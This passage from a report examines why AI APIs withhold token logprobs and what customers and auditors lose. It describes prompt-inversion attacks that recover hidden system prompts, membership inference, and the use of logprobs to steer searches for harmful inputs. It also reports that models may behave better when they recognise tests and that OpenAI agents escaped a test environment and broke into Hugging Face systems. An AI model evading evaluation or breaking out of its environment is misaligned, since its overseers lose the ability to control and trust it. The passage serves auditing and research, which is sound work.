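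The other reasons are inferences from the companies' interests and from research on what logprobs reveal. GPT-5.2, for example, returns logprobs only with reasoning off. OpenAI could have made this rule to keep hidden reasoning from distillers, to avoid publishing misleadingly high probabilities, or to save engineering work. Logprobs can also guide the search for harmful inputs, because they can show that an attempt is getting closer even when the model still refuses.

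### Hidden prompts

A business that builds a product on a language model may want to keep its system prompt secret because competitors could copy it or because it contains private information. Next-token probabilities depend on all the text before them, including the system prompt, so they carry information about it.

Much of this information is in the unlikely tokens. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 as the next token after either of two hidden prompts, but "Lyon" has a probability of 0.0002 after the first and 0.0004 after the second. If the remaining tokens keep the same proportions, the divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.00006 nats, and the reply will almost always be the same. But "Lyon" is twice as likely after the second prompt, and tens of thousands of other tokens could provide similar clues.

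In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to reconstruct a prompt from one complete next-token distribution. The network recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from the pretrained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 23% from the chat version. Many of the other reconstructions had the right form but the wrong details. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

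*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the distributions at many positions in the reply, because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The middle row is for an earlier method that uses only the text of replies.

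| Information used | General instructions | Coding requests | Requests from a helpfulness and safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Full distributions at 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

A long series of full distributions clearly reveals more about a prompt than text does, but a single distribution does not consistently do so, which weakens the case for withholding probabilities to protect prompts. System prompts were also much harder to recover than ordinary requests. The method of Nazir and colleagues scored 89 on general instructions but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, on a scale where 100 means that the recovered prompt has exactly the right tokens.

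These results are also little evidence that prompts can be recovered from the short lists of logprobs that APIs return. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction from a single distribution was generally poor unless they used almost all of it. The later method, by Nazir and colleagues, needs slightly more logprobs per position than the model's width, which usually means thousands. A customer who receives 20 would have to obtain the rest through logit bias, and Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing that option blocks their attack. That change also stops the known attacks on the last layer, so a provider can prevent both and still return output logprobs.

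Prompt logprobs might reveal more than a top-20 list of output logprobs. A model predicts the next token at every position in any text that a user adds after the hidden prompt, and Morris and colleagues suggest that future methods could use all these predictions. Even one number per token could reveal something about the hidden prompt. For example, unusually low surprisal in a question about baggage would hint that the prompt concerns airline tickets. Neither study measured how much of a hidden prompt an outsider could recover this way.

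Researchers have since tried to recover prompts without probabilities. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer the prompt from a reply, using examples that the target model generated. They report near-exact reconstruction and say the method also works on replies from other models. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) stated that no existing method could reliably recover an input from a model's text or logits alone. Their own method recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens, but it also required the model's parameters.

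Attackers can sometimes get the parameters they need. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish their models' parameters while also running public services. An attacker can then test guesses about a hidden prompt on a private copy of the model, whatever the API returns.

### Traces of the training data

A provider may also want to keep outsiders from learning which books, private records or test questions it trained its model on. If a model gives a text an unusually high probability, the text may have been in its training data. Trying to determine whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference.

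The best-known test of this kind is Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The test therefore averages only the lowest logprobs in a text:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

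Here $S$ is the set of the $K$% least probable tokens in the text, and $E$ is the number of tokens in it. A higher score suggests that the model trained on the text. The researchers found that a $K$ of 20 worked best.

Suppose two texts of ten tokens both have a mean logprob of −1.8, and so a perplexity of about 6. In the first, eight tokens have a logprob of −0.5 and two have −6 and −8. In the second, eight have −1.75 and two have −2. With a $K$ of 20, the first text scores −7 and the second scores −2, so the second looks more like training data even though the perplexities are equal.

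The researchers tested Min-K% on 394 Wikipedia pages about events after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older pages. Its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. They also applied it to GPT-3, using excerpts from 100 books in a collection known to contain copyrighted works. For nearly 90% of the books, it classified more than half of the excerpts as training data. Results like these could give a provider a legal motive to withhold prompt logprobs.

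But old and new Wikipedia pages differ in more than whether a model has seen them. New pages contain recent dates, names and events, so a model trained on older text would assign them lower probabilities than old pages even if it had seen neither. The threshold for GPT-3 has the same problem, because the researchers set it by comparing books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with books first published in 2023. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets used for such tests with a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model. It found strong differences between the supposedly seen and unseen texts in every dataset that researchers had assembled after a model's release.

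Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer comparison in *OLMo-Detect*, using OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also removed unseen texts that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. A classifier that only counted words then did no better than guessing. The table gives the AUROC for three tests, averaged over models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, the best of the 15 tests that needed no labelled examples, adjusts a text's probability under the model to account for how well the text compresses. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected, high-quality data.

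| Test | Pretraining data | Mid-training data | Post-training data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The higher figures for the later stages came mostly from purpose-built collections of maths problems. Without those collections, the more effective tests averaged 0.55 to 0.61 at every stage. But the same tests averaged 0.88 on the maths collection GSM8K, so membership inference can work well on some material.

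Poor matching can also distort results in either direction. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues replaced the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones, the AUROC on a collection of mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for Zlib.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the weak results. A model is usually trained on each text only once, among a vast number of others, so a single text may have little effect on it. Unseen texts also overlap with training texts, as when a new article quotes a press release that was in the training data. Min-K% also tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024).

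More powerful tests may reveal more about a model's training data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that an attack that needs far more computation easily beat chance on pretrained models. A provider could reasonably worry about such attacks, or about critics presenting a weak test as proof that a text was in the training data. Both worries apply mainly to prompt logprobs, because these tests score a text that an outsider supplies. They do little to explain why a provider would withhold the logprobs of the model's own answers.

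### The cost of calculating and sending the numbers

One reason to withhold full distributions is their size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the distributions for a thousand-token reply take up 400 megabytes. Nazir and colleagues needed more than 500 gigabytes to store compressed distributions for two million replies of only 16 tokens each. But 20 logprobs per token take up only 80 kilobytes for the thousand-token reply, plus the text of the tokens, so data size is not a good reason to withhold a short list.

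Prompt logprobs require some extra calculation. A server needs to apply the model's last layer only at the final position of the prompt to start a reply, but it must apply that layer at every position to return prompt logprobs. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 2% of the weights, so this adds roughly 2% to the computation needed to process the prompt. The share is larger in small models with large vocabularies. Providers also save money by storing intermediate results for prompt openings that customers send repeatedly. To return logprobs for those openings, they would have to store the logprobs as well or calculate them again.

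A provider can limit these costs without removing the feature. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* made three requests for logprobs from Gemini 1.5 Flash and then received an error about a daily limit. The provider may have set the limit to control costs or to slow down anyone collecting logprobs in bulk, but the error message didn't include the reason.

### Fast decoding, rounding and fixed formats

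Some methods of speeding up text generation make it less obvious which probability an API should report. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model proposes "Paris" with a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6, the server accepts the token with a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the server rejects the token, it picks another in a way that makes the final choices follow the large model's distribution exactly. Only the large model's 0.6 is the token's probability in the usual sense, and the server has already calculated it for the check. Speculative decoding therefore makes it harder to keep track of probabilities but does not prevent a provider from returning logprobs.

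Rounding can make logprobs vary between identical requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests a server is processing. If a logprob changes from −0.50 to −0.51, the probability falls from 0.607 to 0.600, which hardly matters for most uses. But small differences can occasionally change which token ranks highest, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

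A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* complained that OpenAI's logprobs had become "flaky, quantized, error-prone" and said they revealed growing inconsistency in the results. The precision of logprobs can also indicate whether a provider runs its model with coarser arithmetic to save money, which companies rarely disclose. Providers might prefer to keep such details private, although customers have an interest in knowing when a service's quality changes.

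When a reply must follow a fixed format, it can be unclear which probabilities the provider is returning. The software enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a classifier may answer only "positive" or "negative". Before blocking, the model gives these words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and gives the remaining 0.6 to other openings such as "The" or "Sure". After blocking, the two labels have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The original probabilities show that the model would probably have written something else, while the rescaled ones show only how likely each label is relative to the other. Either pair could be useful if the provider stated which one it was returning.

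The empty lists reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* show that this combination of features can fail, but OpenAI had already made it work with GPT-4.1. Similarly, after Gemini 2.5 logprobs stopped working in the ordinary Gemini API, a user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* could still get them through Vertex AI. Technical obstacles therefore cannot fully explain these restrictions. The cost of maintaining a feature across many models and interfaces might still matter, especially if few customers use it.

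### The risk of misreading

A provider may also fear that customers will mistake a token's probability for the chance that the answer is correct. Developers do treat logprobs as confidence scores. The developer in *Get logprobs at output token level*, for example, wanted a score for individual entries in a structured reply. The developer may still have understood the numbers, since even poorly calibrated scores can help rank answers.

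The logprobs of an answer show how likely the model was to write each token, not why. Google invited misunderstanding in a 2025 post, which claimed that, with logprobs, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." The risk of misunderstanding is greatest after hidden reasoning, when a model may assign probabilities near 1 to the tokens of a wrong answer. Poor calibration after post-training adds to the risk.

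Documentation could prevent much of this. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide that OpenAI has since archived, explained that the numbers are log-probabilities of individual output tokens. A fuller guide could state the temperature used and whether the provider had blocked any tokens, and give calibration results for each model version. A customer could also check the probabilities against past cases. If labels with a probability of at least 0.95 had been right only 88% of the time, the customer would know to use the probabilities to rank labels and not as estimates of accuracy.

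Some customers would ignore the guide, but withholding logprobs doesn't stop them from relying on misleading signs of confidence. They can still ask the model how sure it is, which was less reliable than perplexity in some of Goloburda and colleagues' tests. The risk that customers will misread output logprobs is a reason to attach a clear warning to them, particularly when they follow hidden reasoning. That risk is small for prompt logprobs, which describe the customer's own text, because few people would mistake them for the chance that the reply is right.

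## What users lose and what can replace the probabilities

When an API stops returning logprobs, its customers lose a warning signal that required almost no extra computation, since the provider has to calculate the probabilities anyway to generate each reply. In tests by Villani and colleagues, output perplexity detected wrong answers better than chance, but not well enough for a business to accept or reject answers automatically. A business that can check only a tenth of its answers could still use perplexity to choose which ones to check.

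Researchers lose a precise measurement of how likely a model is to give a particular answer. Suppose a model would answer a test question about a dangerous procedure correctly with a probability of 0.02. A researcher with access to the output logprobs could see this from one reading. A researcher who can only read replies could ask 100 times and still have a 13% chance of never seeing the correct answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists this precision among the main benefits of logprobs for people who test models. The benefit is smaller when a model reasons before it answers, because the logprobs then describe only the particular chain of reasoning it wrote.

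### Noticing that a model has changed

A provider can change the model behind an API without announcing it, for example by fine-tuning it, storing its parameters less precisely to save money, or editing the hidden system prompt. A customer's thresholds for perplexity or entropy may then be wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

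Their method for detecting such changes sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. It collects one group of replies early on and another later. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two groups, the size of the change over $n$ tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \bar a_i - \bar b_i \rvert$$

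If one token's average logprob moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −1.2 to −1.6, $S$ is 0.25. Logprobs vary a little between identical requests, so $S$ is rarely 0 even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, the method shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates $S$ each time. If very few shuffles give an $S$ as large as the original, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

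The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models and compared their method with two others. AUROC measures how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones. The cost is for one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
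| Exam questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, but logprob tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected a change when the researchers removed about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the exam questions did so only at a sixteenth.

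Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two of the companies they contacted didn't reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

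Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned logprobs. Several of the same researchers soon developed a way to detect changes to a model without logprobs. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), searches for "border inputs", which are prompts after which two tokens tie as the most likely to come next. If a change to the model raises the logit of one tied token by 0.05, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99%. A prompt with one clearly most likely token would not expose the change, because the model would return the same token before and after.

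Rounding inside the computer makes exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different replies. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then collect three new replies to each at every later check. On altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the next best text-only method reached 0.61 at about the same cost. It costs more than logprob tracking mainly because each check takes 15 requests instead of one.

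These results are strong evidence against the claim that auditors need logprobs to notice silent changes. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice from the host Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another. But they left out expensive models, and their method failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning because they couldn't see the first token the model wrote. Reasoning is also hidden in many leading closed models, so the method may fail on some of the models that return no logprobs.

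An auditor who suspects a host of serving an altered open-weight model can also compare the API's replies with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. This method requires no logprobs from the host, but it can't be used on a closed model.

### The access that outside evaluators receive

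Some companies let outside evaluators test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, meaning evaluators can send requests and read outputs but can't inspect the model's internal calculations.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. The most extensive technical access was to versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. With such versions, testers can see more of what a model can do, but no more of its internal numbers. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had only a week, although under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose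 AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Outside investigators worked under tight limits even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

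Goyal and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of access help an auditor detect lies. They trained small networks to tell lies from honest replies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor could see the reply's text, then also eight numbers summarising its logprobs, then also hidden states. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden state closest to the output, which raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. More data could partly make up for missing hidden states:

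| Access | Example replies | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden states | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One layer of hidden states | 100 | 0.92 |
| One layer of hidden states | 3,000 | 0.98 |

The advantage was less dependable on new kinds of lies. Detectors with full access and all the data averaged only 0.67 on these. On one kind, in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, detectors did best with logprobs and got worse when the auditor added hidden states. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers describe the output in a general way, while hidden states let a detector learn details specific to the lies in its training data.

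Evaluators are asking for more than logprobs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave better during tests. Anthropic found internal signs that its model Mythos Preview recognized it was being tested in 6.5% of cases, but the model's text mentioned this in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore asks for access to hidden activations, raw reasoning and fine-tuning, and for outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own. Apollo makes its money from such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the gap between the two percentages supports its case. Its minimum requirements do not include logprobs, so returning them through a public API would help ordinary customers and independent researchers more than specialist evaluators.

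### Sampling several answers

Customers without logprobs have several substitutes, which detect different kinds of unfamiliarity.

| Substitute | Extra work for each input | What it might detect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers | At least four more replies | Inputs beyond what the model knows |
| Asking the model how sure it is | A few more output tokens or a short second request | Inputs beyond what the model knows |
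| Perplexity under a second model | One pass through an open-weight model | Inputs rare in the second model's training data, or unusual for the application if the customer has fine-tuned it on past inputs |
| Comparison with past inputs | One embedding and a search | Inputs unusual for the application |

To sample answers, a customer sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and measures how much the replies differ. To keep different wordings of one answer from counting as disagreement, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. In the version that Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and software groups answers whose vectors are close together. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

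$$H_s = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Suppose a customer asks ten times when a treaty was signed. Six answers say 1648 in various wordings, three say 1659 and one says 1684. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. If all ten agreed, it would be 0, but if the software wrongly counted ten different wordings as ten different answers, it would be 2.30. The software can also wrongly group different answers together, since two sentences that differ only in a date may have very similar vectors. Long answers contain many facts, so Pesaranghader and Li recommend splitting them up and testing each fact separately.

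According to Villani and colleagues, methods that compare answers usually need at least five of them. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much output as generating one. For models that answer directly, the extra answers may help little, because their Calibrated Entropy Score did about as well with a single answer.

When the model reasons before answering, sampling several answers has an advantage over output logprobs because it can reveal that different chains of reasoning reach different answers. However, the customer has to pay for the reasoning each time.

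A small sample can miss unlikely answers. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 35% chance of never producing it. Entropy estimated from ten attempts also can't exceed 2.30 nats, even when the true figure is 6.91, as it was for the thousand equally likely names. And if the model makes the same mistake every time, the semantic entropy is 0.

### Asking the model how sure it is

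A cheaper method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence. This needs no special API feature, so it works with any chat model. In the 2026 tests by Goloburda and colleagues, stated confidence ranked answers somewhat better than perplexity on questions with one correct answer, but much worse on questions with several. Stated confidence may therefore be a good replacement in applications that ask factual questions with a single short answer, but it is a poor one for open-ended requests.

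Ranking answers well does not make the numbers accurate. A customer can check them with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated confidence and compares each group with its actual accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, out of $n$. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 for another 40, of which 22 are right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The calculation requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. It also measures groups of answers, so it can show that the model is overconfident but not which of its confident answers are wrong.

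### Perplexity under a second model

Sampled answers and stated confidence are evidence about $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer given the input. A customer who wants $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, can measure the input's perplexity under an open-weight model. One pass through a small model takes little compute, and the text can stay on the customer's computers.

The detectors of Arora, Huang and He and of Zhang and colleagues already worked this way, so the approach is hardly a substitute when the goal is to detect inputs that are unusual for one application. The airline could fit a small model to its past requests and use it to detect the pancake recipe, whether or not its chat provider returns probabilities.

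The second model's perplexity is a much less certain substitute for judging whether an input was rare in the closed model's training data, because it reflects the second model's own training. The two models probably learned from much of the same public web text, so their scores should be similar for ordinary prose. They may differ on material that only one company licensed, on less common languages, and on anything published between the two models' training dates. Nobody outside the company can measure how well the scores agree, because the API doesn't return the closed model's. Agreement between two open-weight models would be only indirect evidence that the closed model's scores agree too.

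Perplexity appears to differ meaningfully between models. In *LLMDet*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2023) calculated the perplexity of texts under eight language models and trained a classifier to tell from these numbers which model had written each text, or whether a person had. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, averaged about 0.95 out of 1 across the sources. The classifier could not have done this if the eight models had given every text the same perplexity. The models are old, and most of the texts were machine-written, so the result does not show how much perplexity would differ between current models on a customer's prompts.

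The same problem affects scores for answers. Pesaranghader and Li point out that when a second model scores a closed model's answer, the result measures the second model's uncertainty. That model might assign a low probability to a correct fact that only the closed model has learned, or a high probability to a familiar falsehood.

### Comparing an input with past inputs

A detector can also work without language-model probabilities. The customer uses an embedding model to turn past inputs into stored vectors, then measures how far each new input is from its nearest neighbours among them. To set a threshold, the customer can hold back 1,000 past inputs, measure their distances from the rest in the same way, and flag any new input whose distance is greater than 950 of those distances. The detector would then flag about 5% of ordinary inputs.

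T3, the detector that Ganguly and colleagues tested, works similarly. Its results depended heavily on the inputs, and it was less reliable on harmful requests written in ordinary language than on toxic text.

For the airline, this detector would flag the pancake recipe and pass the question about tomorrow's flight. It would also pass a booking record in the company's own layout, because the store holds many such records, even if the chat model had never seen anything like it in training. Unlike perplexity and entropy, the detector's scores do not change when the provider replaces the chat model. But whether flagged inputs get worse answers may change with the new model, so the customer still needs to check some answers.

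### Arrangements between full access and none

Some intermediate arrangements already exist. Several APIs return short lists of output logprobs, and companies give selected evaluators access that ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside experts to test its frontier models. Nothing in the published accounts of these tests suggests that testers normally receive prompt logprobs.

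Other plans are still proposals. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators. The middle level, "grey-box" access, would include logprobs, some hidden activations and fine-tuning. They suggest that evaluators could use an API with extra features while the parameters stay on the company's servers, with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and records of every query as safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that relates types of access to their risks. These arrangements would answer most of the security objections, because a vetted auditor whose queries are recorded is a much smaller threat than an anonymous customer, but they wouldn't help a developer who wants to monitor an application.

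A provider could instead give everyone less precise logprobs. Rounding each one to the nearest 0.1 would change the mean logprob by at most 0.05, so the perplexity would be within about 5% of the true value, and usually much closer because the errors mostly cancel. This is accurate enough for a warning signal. However, rounding could hide the small shifts that logprob tracking detects, and it would not stop anyone from using the numbers for distillation.

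*LLMDet* describes another option. Its software checks a text by looking up the probability of each token after the preceding few words in a table prepared in advance, without running the language models. A model's owner could supply this table. With these approximate perplexities, the classifier's score fell from about 0.95 to 0.88, but it ran about five times faster. The table would take up roughly half a gigabyte per model and would miss anything that depends on more than a few words of context. If it listed thousands of probabilities for each phrase, it might also give an attacker enough information to recover the model's last layer.

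In the simplest hypothetical scheme for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the provider would return one score per prompt, such as its perplexity. But an exact score would let customers work out the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose the log-probability of a prompt's first nine tokens is −18.0 and that of its first ten is −20.5. The difference, −2.5, is the logprob of the tenth token. A customer could recover all the prompt's logprobs by sending it one token longer each time, and could learn as much of the next-token distribution as their budget allowed by trying different last tokens.

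A coarse score would prevent most of this. The provider could report only whether a prompt's perplexity was in the highest 1%, 5% or 20% of prompts of similar length. The customer would have to trust the calculation, and the reference set would be the provider's traffic rather than the customer's. The score would also have the weaknesses of perplexity. But unlike a score from a second model, it would come from the model the customer is using.
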